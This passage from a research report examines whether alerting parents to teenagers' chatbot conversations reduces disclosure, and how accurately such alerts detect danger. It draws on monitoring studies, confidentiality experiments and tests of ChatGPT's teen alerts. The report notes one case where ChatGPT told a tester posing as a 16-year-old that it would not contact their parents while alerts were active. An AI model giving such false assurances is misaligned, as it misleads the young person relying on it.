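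Some of these results could be due to chance. Four of the 24 estimates (12 groups, two kinds of monitoring) were significant, and about one would be expected to be even if monitoring had no effect in any group. Most groups had fewer than 100 teenagers, which makes it hard to detect small effects or compare groups reliably. The study also shares many cities and researchers with the 2026 one, so the two may include some of the same families and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

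The results for secrecy were more consistent. Kapetanovic and colleagues found no sign in any group that parents' asking or control changed how many secrets teenagers kept two years later. In every group, teenagers who disclosed more at 13 tended to have parents who asked more at 15. These findings don't justify giving parents transcripts in Manila and only danger alerts in Stockholm, because families within a country differ too much and no one in these studies was reading chatbot conversations.

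### Parental-control apps and location tracking

Software can collect far more than a parent can by briefly looking through a teenager's phone. According to Park and colleagues, parental-control apps often show parents which websites a teenager visits, which apps they install, whom they call and where they are. Some also show parents the text of messages. Using such an app is more like having access to transcripts than asking a teenager questions is.

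Most research on these apps is about online safety or what families think of the apps, and little of it is about whether teenagers keep talking to their parents. Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone reviewed studies of parental controls in 2024 and found benefits in some, harm in others and no effect in still others. This is unsurprising, since "parental controls" can mean anything from setting a bedtime limit to sending parents a copy of every text.

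Park and colleagues describe one alternative, an app that lets the family negotiate which contacts to trust with text messages. Parents and teenagers who valued privacy, trust and a balance of power in the family preferred it to ordinary parental controls. But families with those values may already talk more easily, so their preference doesn't show that the app would help a family whose members don't trust each other.

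In a 2018 study, Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews of 37 online safety apps, all posted by teenagers and younger children. About three-quarters of the reviews gave the app one star. Many complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. However, people who post reviews are often annoyed, and a child may give one star to an app that limits screen time as readily as to one that reads their messages.

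In a separate survey of 215 parents and teenagers that year, Ghosh and colleagues found that teenagers whose parents used monitoring apps had experienced more trouble online. The apps may have failed to protect them or driven them to riskier places, but parents are more likely to install an app after something has gone wrong. The same uncertainty about cause and effect affects much of the research on snooping.

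Location tracking has received less attention. When Pew Research Center surveyed American parents of teenagers for a report in 2016, 16% said they had tracked their teenager's location by phone. The practice is probably more common now that sharing a location takes a few taps. Parents learn much the same thing from it as from a rule that teenagers must say where they are going, and the Swedish study found no drop in how much teenagers told their parents after such rules became stricter.

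A teenager who has to say "I'm going to Elsa's" may go on to explain why, whereas a dot on a map shows only where they are. Location sharing also continues all day, including on a walk the teenager wanted to take alone. Many teenagers would probably accept it for a journey home at midnight but dislike it on a Tuesday afternoon, which suggests sharing a location only for particular trips.

A study would settle whether monitoring software makes teenagers tell their parents less if it measured how much they told their parents before the family installed the software, assigned some families to use it and others to wait, and measured again months later. Without such a study, it is reasonable to take teenagers' complaints seriously, but not to assume that every app makes them stop talking.

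### Which reports are like asking, and which are like snooping

When a parent asks a question, the teenager knows about it, can decline to answer and chooses the words. Snooping takes away all three. If an assistant reports to parents openly, the teenager knows about it but still can't decline or choose the words, so open reporting is more honest than secret reporting but still not the same as asking.

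A report that the teenager freely chooses to send should do little harm, because the teenager is still the one telling the parent. An assistant's suggestion to tell a parent is closer to asking than to monitoring, as long as the teenager can refuse.

Danger alerts are more like a household rule. Teenagers can't decline an alert when danger arises, but they know beforehand what triggers one, and the triggers concern safety, an area where teenagers mostly accept their parents' authority. The research gives little reason to think that such a narrow rule would make a teenager stop talking about school or friends. An alert could feel much more like spying if it surprised the teenager or concerned something they thought was private.

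Topic summaries cover personal matters as well as safety, and teenagers can't keep a topic off the list. The Swedish results on rules are only mildly reassuring here, because those rules were about evenings out and permission, not what a teenager was curious about. Few teenagers would probably mind their parents seeing "homework" on the list, but many could mind "sexual health".

Letting parents read transcripts is the closest to snooping, even when the teenager knows about it. A teenager who knows hasn't been deceived, but may still feel that their parents "have to know everything", which is one of the complaints Dietvorst and colleagues measured. The studies that link secrecy to teenagers feeling their privacy has been invaded count that feeling even if the parents hid nothing. Telling teenagers about the access therefore spares them the shock of discovering it, but they may still resent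 it.

Open access might do less damage than the comparison suggests, because a teenager who knows the terms can argue about them. They might agree to let a parent read the conversations for a month after a crisis, or only when both are present. Such an agreement gives the teenager some control, which they don't have when a parent switches on a setting alone and never revisits it.

A report could also lead teenagers to tell their parents less even if it annoys nobody. In the Swedish study, when parents asked more, teenagers later told them more, and the reverse was also true. A father who gets a weekly list may feel he already knows how his daughter is doing and stop asking about her week. If the pattern also holds for decreases, she will then tell him less. Designers could guard against this by making the report prompt parents' questions instead of answering them.

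How a parent responds to a report probably matters as much as what it contains, and no setting in the app can control that response. A mother who sees "relationships" in a topic summary might ask how things are with her son's friends and accept a short answer, which would probably do little harm. If she is instead cold to him for three days because of something she guessed from the same summary, she is using psychological control, which Selçuk and colleagues link to teenagers telling their parents less.

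For the 15-year-old, these findings count most strongly against reporting the question about contraception, which is largely a personal matter. They count less against asking about the party or setting rules for it. They are least informative about self-harm, because the questions about disclosure didn't cover it. A parent might reasonably accept less everyday conversation in exchange for learning that their child was in danger, but only if the teenager would still mention the danger knowing it could be reported.

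## Whether teenagers hold back when they expect to be reported

A danger alert can reach a parent only if the teenager mentions the danger to the assistant. Teenagers face a similar decision about what to tell a doctor when some of it may get back to their parents, and researchers have studied that decision since the 1970s. Many teenagers say they would tell a doctor less, or stop going, if their parents might find out. There is less evidence on what they actually do, but it mostly matches what they say. Nobody seems to have measured whether teenagers hold back with chatbots in the same way.

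### What a doctor's promise changes

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) describes an experiment with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. The researchers recruited in compulsory classes, where 92% of students took part, so they didn't hear only from teenagers who like talking about their health. Each student listened to one of three randomly assigned versions of a recorded visit to a doctor. The doctor promised to keep everything confidential, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would go back.

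The share of teenagers willing to discuss sex, drugs or their mental health was 39% when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality and 46.5% when the doctor promised it, either completely or with exceptions. The promises had a larger effect on willingness to return, which rose from 53% to 67%. Exceptions reduced that benefit, with 72% willing to return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality and 62% to the one who made a conditional promise.

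A conditional promise therefore seems better than silence, although the gap between 53% and 62% is small enough to be partly chance. That gives an assistant's maker a reason to state its terms at the start. But more than half of the students wouldn't discuss sensitive subjects even after a promise, so fear of a report is only one reason teenagers stay quiet.

No doctor on the recordings said that parents would hear everything, which would have been the closest match to letting parents read transcripts. The experiment therefore can't show how many students would have kept quiet if they had been told that.

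Teenagers may also not believe a conditional promise of privacy. *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004) describes a small 2001 study in which Ford and two colleagues read high school students a statement that talk about sex and drugs would stay private, except in cases such as possible abuse or suicidal thoughts. Even so, 62% thought a doctor would tell their parents about a sexually transmitted infection, and 13% thought the same about prescription contraceptives.

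A teenager whose ChatGPT account is linked to a parent's could wrongly assume that OpenAI will report a question about the pill to their mother, and so might not ask it. When teenagers think a narrow reporting rule is broader than it is, they may hold back questions without their parents learning anything more.

### What girls at family planning clinics said they would do

In spring 1999, Reddy, Fleming and Swain asked girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted prescription contraceptives (*Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, 2002). 950 girls, or 85%, responded.

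Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other infections. The figure was 56% among 17-year-olds and 49% among Black girls.

The 59% includes girls who would delay a single test as well as those who would stay away altogether. Jones and Boonstra reviewed this survey and two from the late 1970s, and in all three most girls (52% to 77%) said they would keep coming. Fewer than 5% in each survey said they would stop having sex. In the Wisconsin survey, 14% said they would have unprotected sex. The equivalent with an AI assistant is a teenager who still goes to a party but doesn't ask the assistant how to stay safe there.

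Although the survey made clear that the clinic would tell parents only about contraceptives, 11% of the girls said they would also give up or delay tests or treatment for infections. This is a problem for reporting rules that vary by subject. A teenager who knows that "sexual health" appears in a topic summary might also stop asking about self-harm, even if the maker has promised to treat that separately.

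These surveys could be misleading in either direction. The researchers questioned girls who had already come to a clinic, so they missed anyone too worried about her parents to go. On the other hand, MDedge's *Study parental notification laws may lead more teen pregnancies* describes a national survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in which about 60% said their parents knew they were there. A report can't deter a girl whose parents already know, so any effect must fall mostly on the others.

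Teenagers' willingness to see a doctor also depends on the subject. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 86% of those with a regular doctor said they would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would do so for questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs that they wanted to keep private.

### What teenagers did when the rules changed

A girl who tells a researcher that she would never come back may change her mind when she thinks she is pregnant. Knowing what teenagers did after the rules actually changed is more useful, and Jones and Boonstra describe two such cases.

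Connecticut required a parent's consent for a minor's HIV test until October 1992. In the year after the state dropped the requirement, minors made 44% more visits to testing sites and had 104% more tests. Testing fell among 18- to 22-year-olds, whom the change didn't affect, so a general rise in concern about HIV probably doesn't explain the increase among minors.

McHenry County, Illinois, made the opposite change in April 1998, when its only public health clinic began requiring a parent's consent before giving minors prescription contraceptives. Over the next two years, the share of births to women under 19 rose in the county and fell in similar counties nearby.

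Both cases suggest that teenagers act on their fear of involving a parent. But a consent rule is stricter than a report because it lets the parent refuse, so some minors in Connecticut may have asked for a test before 1992 and been unable to get one. Births in one county could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the clinic.

The evidence most relevant to danger alerts concerns suicidal thoughts. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2003 study by Lothen-Kline and colleagues of young people aged 12 to 17. Of those promised confidentiality, 8% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 1% of those told that the researchers would share such information with parents. If suicidal thoughts were equally common in both groups, about seven out of eight teenagers who would have reported them in confidence kept quiet when they expected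 their parents to be told.

That is a very large effect, and it concerns what teenagers actually disclosed. However, Ruiz-Canela and colleagues don't say whether the terms were assigned at random. If they weren't, the groups may have differed in other ways. A suicidal teenager also gains very little from answering a research questionnaire honestly. Someone who writes to an assistant at midnight wants an answer, and may accept a greater risk of being reported to get one.

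Experience with online medical records is more reassuring. Many health services let parents see a child's records online, which is a little like letting them see chat transcripts. *Views, Use, and Experiences of Web-Based Access to Pediatric Electronic Health Records* cites an opinion survey in which 83% of respondents thought teenagers would discuss sensitive matters less if their parents could see the records. But *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* reports that research on teenagers who have used such systems has found no major concerns about confidentiality. People may overestimate how much parental access discourages teenagers from speaking openly. The review also warns about teenagers with controlling parents. These teenagers would suffer most from a breach of confidentiality and could easily be missing from this research.

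### After a therapist tells a parent

For *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (2021), Fox, Bettis and colleagues used Instagram advertisements to recruit more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A report to their parents was a real possibility for these teenagers, and worry about it was their most common reason for not being honest with a therapist or paediatrician.

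Some therapists had told a parent without the teenager's permission, or forced the teenager to do it. Others had asked first, or helped the teenager tell the parent during a session. Teenagers who had experienced only the forceful approach reported hiding things and lying the most afterwards, and were the least willing to tell a therapist about self-harm or suicidal thoughts in future. Most of those who had experienced only the cooperative approach said it hadn't affected their relationships with their parents or therapist. Many said it had made them more open in therapy.

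This supports warning a teenager before an alert goes out and helping them tell the parent themselves, but it doesn't prove that the forceful approach caused teenagers to hide things later. Therapists probably override a teenager most often when the danger is greatest or the teenager refuses to involve their parents, and those teenagers may have been more inclined to hide things anyway. Only 64 participants had experienced the forceful approach alone, and all of them were relying on memory.

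*Non-disclosing youth*, an Australian survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy, found that 39% had never told their therapist about their suicidal thoughts. The most common reason was doubt that the therapist would keep them confidential.

Fox and colleagues also found that teenagers were more likely to disclose self-harm and suicidal thoughts when a professional asked about them directly. An assistant that asks directly might therefore lead teenagers to disclose some of what they would otherwise withhold because they expect to be reported. But even when asked, 17% to 36% of the teenagers had not told their therapists, depending on whether the question was about self-harm, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt.

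Surveys like these can easily miss the teenagers who hide the most. *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* points out that its participants needed a parent's permission, which would have put off anyone whose parents didn't know about their suicidal thoughts. Fox and colleagues avoided the problem by not requiring parental permission.

### Chatbots and school monitoring software

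No study appears to have measured what teenagers wrote to a chatbot before and after they learned that a parent would get reports. No one seems to have counted how many moved to another chatbot, or refused to link an account, because of such reports. Companies may know more, since they can see when teenagers unlink their accounts, but they wouldn't see what a teenager then typed into a competitor's app.

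The available evidence is anecdotal. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, one parent who checked their child's chats knew that the child was deleting some of them. A parent who didn't know this could be reassured by the chats that remained. One teenager wrote that they told their parents and friends nothing and confided in "only ChatGPT".

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user left a platform after it asked to verify their face, because they feared that someone could hack or identify them. Another felt able to say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge them. These posts show that some young people leave when they feel exposed, and that some confide in a chatbot because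 no one else seems to be listening in. However, a few posts can't show how common either reaction is, and a face scan isn't the same as a report to a parent.

In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Jonathan Cantor, who worked on the survey by McBain and colleagues, said that many young people appeared to ask chatbots for mental health advice "without the knowledge of parents, clinicians or other adults". Being reported would remove their reason for using a chatbot if they chose it for privacy, but might matter less if they chose it because it was free and answered immediately.

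It isn't clear whether teenagers would hold back more from a chatbot than from a doctor. They can switch to another chatbot in seconds, while finding another doctor may take weeks. But seeing a doctor reminds them that an adult is listening, and a teenager who linked a chatbot account months ago may have forgotten the link.

School monitoring should be a good source of evidence, because so many pupils experience it. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a summary of survey research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, 89% of teachers said their school used software to monitor students online. In the organisation's 2021 survey of students, about six in ten agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because of monitoring. This is some evidence of self-censorship, but the students were describing their own behaviour, and they were thinking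 of monitoring by their school rather than their parents.

Schools and the companies that supply them have published little that outsiders could use to check whether teenagers hold back when they expect to be reported. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, has sued a Texas school district to find out how much it monitors its students.

A chatbot company could run a much better test. It could introduce topic summaries in some regions a few months before others, tell families when the summaries start, and compare how often teenagers in each region ask about sex, drugs or their mental health. It would also have to survey the teenagers, because fewer questions could mean that they had stopped asking or had switched to another chatbot.

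### A model of reporting and holding back

A simple model shows what a parent could gain or lose from reports. For each thing that matters, let a be the chance that the teenager tells the parent directly. If they don't, b is the chance that they tell the assistant, and r is the share of what they tell it that reaches the parent. The chance that the parent learns of it is then:

a + (1 − a)br

The chance that the teenager tells either the parent or the assistant is a + (1 − a)b. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

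| Situation | a | b | r | Parent learns | Teenager tells parent or assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Full reporting, teenager behaves as before | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full reporting, teenager tells the assistant less | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Full reporting, teenager tells both less | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Danger alerts, teenager tells the assistant slightly less | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

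Without reports, the parent learns half of what matters. If the teenager behaves as before, full reporting raises this to 80%. If the teenager instead becomes guarded with both the parent and the assistant, the parent learns 46%, slightly less than with no reports.

Reports can leave the parent knowing less only if a falls, meaning the teenager tells the parent less than before. If a stays the same, anything the assistant reports is a gain for the parent, even if the teenager tells it very little. If a falls, the assistant's reports have to make up the difference. When a drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the parent breaks even if 0.4 + 0.6b = 0.5, so b must be about 0.17. The more a drops, the more the teenager must still confide in the assistant for the parent to break even.

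| Chance that the teenager still tells the parent (a), down from 0.5 | Lowest b at which full reporting leaves the parent no worse informed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 |

These thresholds assume that the parent notices everything the teenager writes to the assistant. If the parent notices only half of what matters, r is 0.5, and the threshold when a is 0.4 doubles to about 0.33.

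The last column of the first table is more worrying. It shows the chance that the teenager tells either the parent or the assistant, which falls from 80% to 46% in the worst case. In the milder case, where the teenager tells the parent as much as before, it falls to 55%. In that case the parent is slightly better informed than with no reports, but in 25 cases out of 100 a teenager who would have confided in the assistant now tells neither. How bad this is depends on how the assistant would have responded. A good one might have persuaded the teenager to see a doctor, but the families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT made things worse.

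### How well the studies support the numbers

For suicidal thoughts, 0.5 is a reasonable value for a. Jones, Boyd and colleagues interviewed teenagers and their parents. Half the parents of teenagers who had ever had such thoughts didn't know, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Parents often unaware of adolescents' suicidal thoughts*. Some of the parents who did know may have noticed without being told, so fewer than half of the teenagers may have told them. For contraception, a is probably lower. Jones and Boonstra describe an older study of 95 mothers whose daughters had visited a family planning clinic. Two-thirds of the mothers knew about the visit, but only half of those had heard about it from their daughter, so a is about one third.

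The starting value of b is mostly a guess. In the Australian survey, 61% of the young people had told their therapist about suicidal thoughts at some point, which is close to 0.6, but no comparable figure exists for chatbots. The share of all young people who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice doesn't measure b either, because many of those who haven't asked may have had nothing to ask about.

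The fall in b from 0.6 to 0.1 is proportionally smaller than the drop from 8% to 1% that Lothen-Kline and colleagues found, which would reduce a b of 0.6 to 0.075. Ford and colleagues found much smaller effects, but they compared promises of confidentiality and did not test a doctor who reports everything. Their result is a better guide to danger alerts, which come with a conditional promise. In their study, 62% were willing to return when the promise had exceptions and 72% when it had none. Reducing b in the same proportion gives the 0.52 in the table's last row. The r of 0.7 in that row is an assumption about how often the software recognises danger.

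The fall in a from 0.5 to 0.4 has the weakest support. Studies of monitoring at home mostly found small effects on how much teenagers told their parents, and some found none. Fox and colleagues' findings are more concerning. Teenagers whose therapists had told a parent against their will often said this made them less willing to be honest with their parents. So the 46% is best read as what could happen in a family that reacts badly. In most families, full reporting would more likely leave the parent somewhat better informed and the teenager with one less place to seek help.

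Reports could also raise a. In the surveys from the late 1970s, between 9% and 18% of girls said they would keep using the clinic under a notification rule even though their parents didn't yet know. Presumably, they would have told their parents or let the clinic do it. A teenager who knows an alert is coming might likewise tell their mother first. If a rose to 0.55 and b fell to 0.3, a parent with full reporting would learn about 69% of what matters.

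The model leaves out friends, whom the teenagers in the study by Fox and colleagues told more often than anyone else. A teenager who tells neither a parent nor the assistant may not be alone with the problem, though a friend of the same age can't do much about a plan for that night. The model also treats everything that matters as equally important. In the example, the 15-year-old's parent probably loses little by never hearing about the contraception question, but a teenager who is afraid to ask it could end up pregnant. Parents most need to know about thoughts of self-harm, but the study by Lothen-Kline and colleagues suggests that the promise of a report could silence most of the teenagers it is meant to protect.

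## Whether an assistant can tell when a parent must be told

Suppose the 15-year-old writes about self-harm on a ChatGPT account linked to their mother's. Before OpenAI alerts her, its software has to pick out that conversation from millions of others, and a trained reviewer has to agree that it looks serious. Either can miss a teenager in danger or alarm a family over a song lyric. Conditional confidentiality and the backstop in assisted telling both depend on the software and the reviewer getting it right.

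OpenAI has published little about how well its alerts to parents work. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky, 2026) listed what outsiders couldn't find out when the company announced the product, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one. Common Sense Media, which published the list, then ran its own tests.

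### More than a dozen accounts and no alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published its results in *ChatGPT for Teens* in October 2026. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. Many concerned other topics, such as homework and role-play, but two of the tests show how the alerts behave.

In one test of ChatGPT, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers. Amara, 14, asked for a plan to end her life. Priya, 13, asked how to injure herself more seriously, and when ChatGPT redirected her, she disguised the question as one about cooking. Vivian, 17, was restricting her food and had felt faint after practice, and Elise, 16, had been purging for a year. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All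 included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

The other test ran a long list of mental health prompts on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Psychiatrists decided beforehand which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
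| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| When the alerts came | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

Two alerts in 450 prompts is a poor measure of the share of dangers the system caught, because a single alert can cover a whole conversation and a message that calls for a helpline number doesn't always call for an email to a parent. All 450 prompts also came from one account, so its parent would have learned that something was wrong from two alerts, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating.

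That parent's lack of information afterwards is more worrying. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no further alerts followed on either subject, although the testers kept raising both. A mother who received the first alert in August and talked to her child about it might take the silence in September as a sign of recovery.

The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. This may be true, but a system that ignored history could produce the same results. Suppose each crisis message has a 1% chance of triggering an alert, whatever came before it. An account that sends 20 such messages has an 18% chance of at least one alert, and an account that sends 251 has a 92% chance. The accounts also differed in that the new ones were free and the ones that produced alerts were paid.

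Neither test covered what is probably the most common case, in which a teenager uses ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time. The institute suggests that this teenager may be no better protected than the new accounts were, which is a reasonable worry that nobody has tested.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes the findings, mainly because of timing. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) attributes the delay to OpenAI's check of a parent's identity, which can take several hours and is meant to avoid linking a teenager to the wrong adult. For linked accounts, the company says it has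 committed to alerting parents within an hour.

The institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but hasn't said how many accounts are in each group, which affects how strong its evidence is. If working alerts caught 60% of conversations like these, the chance of getting no alerts would be about 6% with three fully linked accounts (0.4³) and 0.4% with six. Getting none from three accounts could therefore be chance, but getting none from six would be strong evidence that the alerts weren't working.

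OpenAI's explanation also can't cover the three-day delay before the launch, since the tests on that account ran for several weeks. Even where the explanation holds, families could be without alerts during the delay. Parents may well link accounts on the evening they start to worry, when they would least expect to wait. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after reading a draft of the assessment. It could tell the parent and the teenager on screen when the alerts become active.

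Both sides have interests in the dispute. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children online, but ABC News notes that it also takes money from OpenAI. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that its funders include makers of products it evaluates, and says that it keeps full editorial independence. The funding would more plausibly make the institute lenient with OpenAI than harsh, yet it gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk". OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media when it designed the parental controls in 2025, and quoted one of the group's directors, Robbie Torney, calling them "a good starting point".

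Complaints about slow alerts are older than this dispute. Soon after the controls launched in September 2025, Boyle wrote on Movieguide, a film review site, that alerts sometimes took up to 24 hours or didn't arrive at all. Boyle didn't say who had tested the alerts or how many times, so the report is weak evidence, and OpenAI has since changed the system. The two alerts after the August launch came much faster.

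### What the chatbot noticed when no alert came

ChatGPT's replies suggest that it often recognised trouble even when no parent heard about it. Both before and after the launch, the institute ran 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of its replies, up from 87%. It referred the teenager to a helpline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource in 74%, down from 77%. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, it named a helpline 77% of the time, down from 88%.

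*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that, in its larger-scale data, helplines appeared more often to users under 18 over the same period. OpenAI and the institute could both be right, because the institute repeated the same prompts, whereas OpenAI's total would also rise if more teenagers brought up suicide.

An alert system needs much better evidence to notify a parent than a chatbot needs to suggest that a teenager talk to an adult, because a mistaken alert does more harm. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of the 30 called for one. Those mistakes matter little because a teenager can skip a helpline number in a second, whereas a mistaken alert frightens a parent, who then goes to check on the teenager.

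An assistant can get better evidence by asking. Before the launch, almost all of ChatGPT's replies to these crisis prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but afterwards only 13% contained one. A teenager who writes "I can't do this anymore" may mean their chemistry coursework, and asking "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" would often clear this up. But the chatbot would have to be honest about the consequences. On one linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester playing a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents. A teenager who believed this could feel tricked if OpenAI then alerted their parents.

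### Why most alarms could be false

Acute danger is rare in any given week, so it is hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers in a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 are in acute danger this week, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would raise 900 true alarms and, among the other 999,000 teenagers, 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

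A stricter detector might catch 60% of the real cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other teenagers. It would raise 600 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 38% of its alarms would be correct. But it would miss 400 teenagers in danger, compared with 100 for the first detector.

In general, if p is the share of teenagers in danger, s the share of those the detector catches, and f the share of the others it wrongly flags, then:

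share of alarms that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, the share of alarms that are correct depends much more on f than on s. In the first example, raising s from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

The invented figure of one in 1,000 is close to the best public number. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At that rate, about 12% of the first detector's alarms and 47% of the second's would be right. However, the estimate covers users of all ages, and users whose conversations show signs of planning may not be in acute danger.

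The institute compares ChatGPT unfavourably with AI mental health apps made for teenagers. When testers made the same kind of disclosure on those apps, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. Detection is easier on such apps because many people use them because they are struggling. If 5% of users were in acute danger, about 83% of the first detector's alerts would be correct, with no improvement to the software. These teenagers are harder to detect on ChatGPT because many people use it for other things, such as help with quadratic equations.

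Whether 8% is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The first detector raises about 11 false alarms for each real one, which is acceptable to someone who would tolerate 19 to help one teenager, but not if their limit is four. False alarms also add up over time. If every teenager who is not in danger had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each week, about 41% of their families would get at least one within a year, compared with about 5% with the stricter detector.

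The same teenagers would probably trigger false alerts again and again, because the software could often mistake writing horror stories or listening to bleak music for a warning sign. Their parents would soon learn to ignore the alerts, and might then ignore a real one.

### What human reviewers add, and what they cost

A person who reads the conversation can often see at once that a teenager is quoting a lyric. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the real alarms. The last column of the table shows how many conversations they must read each week.

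| System | Real cases reported | Real cases missed | False alarms sent | Alarms that are right | Conversations read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | 0 |
| Stricter detector alone | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% | 0 |
| First detector with review | 810 | 190 | 999 | 45% | 10,890 |
| Stricter detector with review | 540 | 460 | 100 | 84% | 1,599 |

With review, the first detector sends as many false alarms as the stricter detector does alone, but it reaches 210 more teenagers in danger. With these numbers, a company does better to let its software flag freely and have people review the flags than to use stricter software.

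Reviewing flagged conversations takes money and time. At ten minutes each, 10,890 conversations take 1,815 hours a week, or about 45 people working full time. Enough reviewers also have to be on duty when teenagers are upset. If the flags arrived evenly, about 65 would come in each hour, and 11 reviewers on duty could just keep up. If 130 came in each hour between nine and midnight, 192 conversations would be waiting by midnight, nearly three hours' work for the same 11 people. An alert promised within an hour would be late for many of those families. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether queues like this explain any of the delays that testers saw.

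Most of the teenagers who lose privacy are in no danger. They wrote 9,990 of the 10,890 conversations that strangers read in this example. Reviewers dismiss nine out of ten of the flags on these teenagers, and their parents never find out, which is much better than a false alarm. But a teenager who was promised privacy might still mind that an employee had read what they wrote on their worst evening.

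Reviewers can also make mistakes that more staff won't fix. They see only the text, so they can't hear a flat voice or notice that a teenager has given away their guitar. A clinician who isn't sure can ask another question, but a reviewer has to decide from what the teenager already wrote. This is one more reason for the chatbot to ask follow-up questions before the conversation ends.

### What happened when schools tried it

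American schools have used similar alerts for years. The company Gaggle scans what pupils write in their school accounts, and its employees check what the software flags before they notify the school. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed more than 1,200 alerts that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, had received over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One former pupil told reporters that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

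About a third of the alerts were worth sending, even after a human check. The figure is only a rough guide to what parents might receive, because officials could count an alert as useful without thinking a pupil was in acute danger, and Gaggle also looks for other things, such as threats and nudity. The analysis also couldn't show how many pupils in danger the software had missed, because it covered only the alerts the school received.

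A wrong alert can do harm, depending on who acts on it. In Tennessee, a school's monitoring software flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke about killing people, which she had made in a chat with friends. Police arrested her and, according to her family's lawsuit, strip-searched her and held her overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a chance to teach her something. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which officials had a pupil taken to hospital involuntarily. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, but for the others the response itself could have been very frightening.

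An alert to a parent should usually do less harm, because most parents will check on their child themselves instead of calling the police. This is a good argument for alerting parents first and contacting the authorities only in emergencies. But that approach doesn't help a teenager whose parent reacts as badly as the worst of these schools did.

### One alarming message or a month of worrying ones

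A detector also needs a definition of danger, and adults don't agree on one. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people, some of them parents and some with a background in developmental psychology. The main interviews took two to three hours each. Participants saw excerpts from real conversations between young people aged 13 to 21 and characters on Character.AI, and explained what worried them, where they would draw the line and what they would want done.

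Parents tended to call a conversation high risk after a single event, such as a mention of suicide or a bit of flirting. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or a dependence on the character that lasted for weeks.

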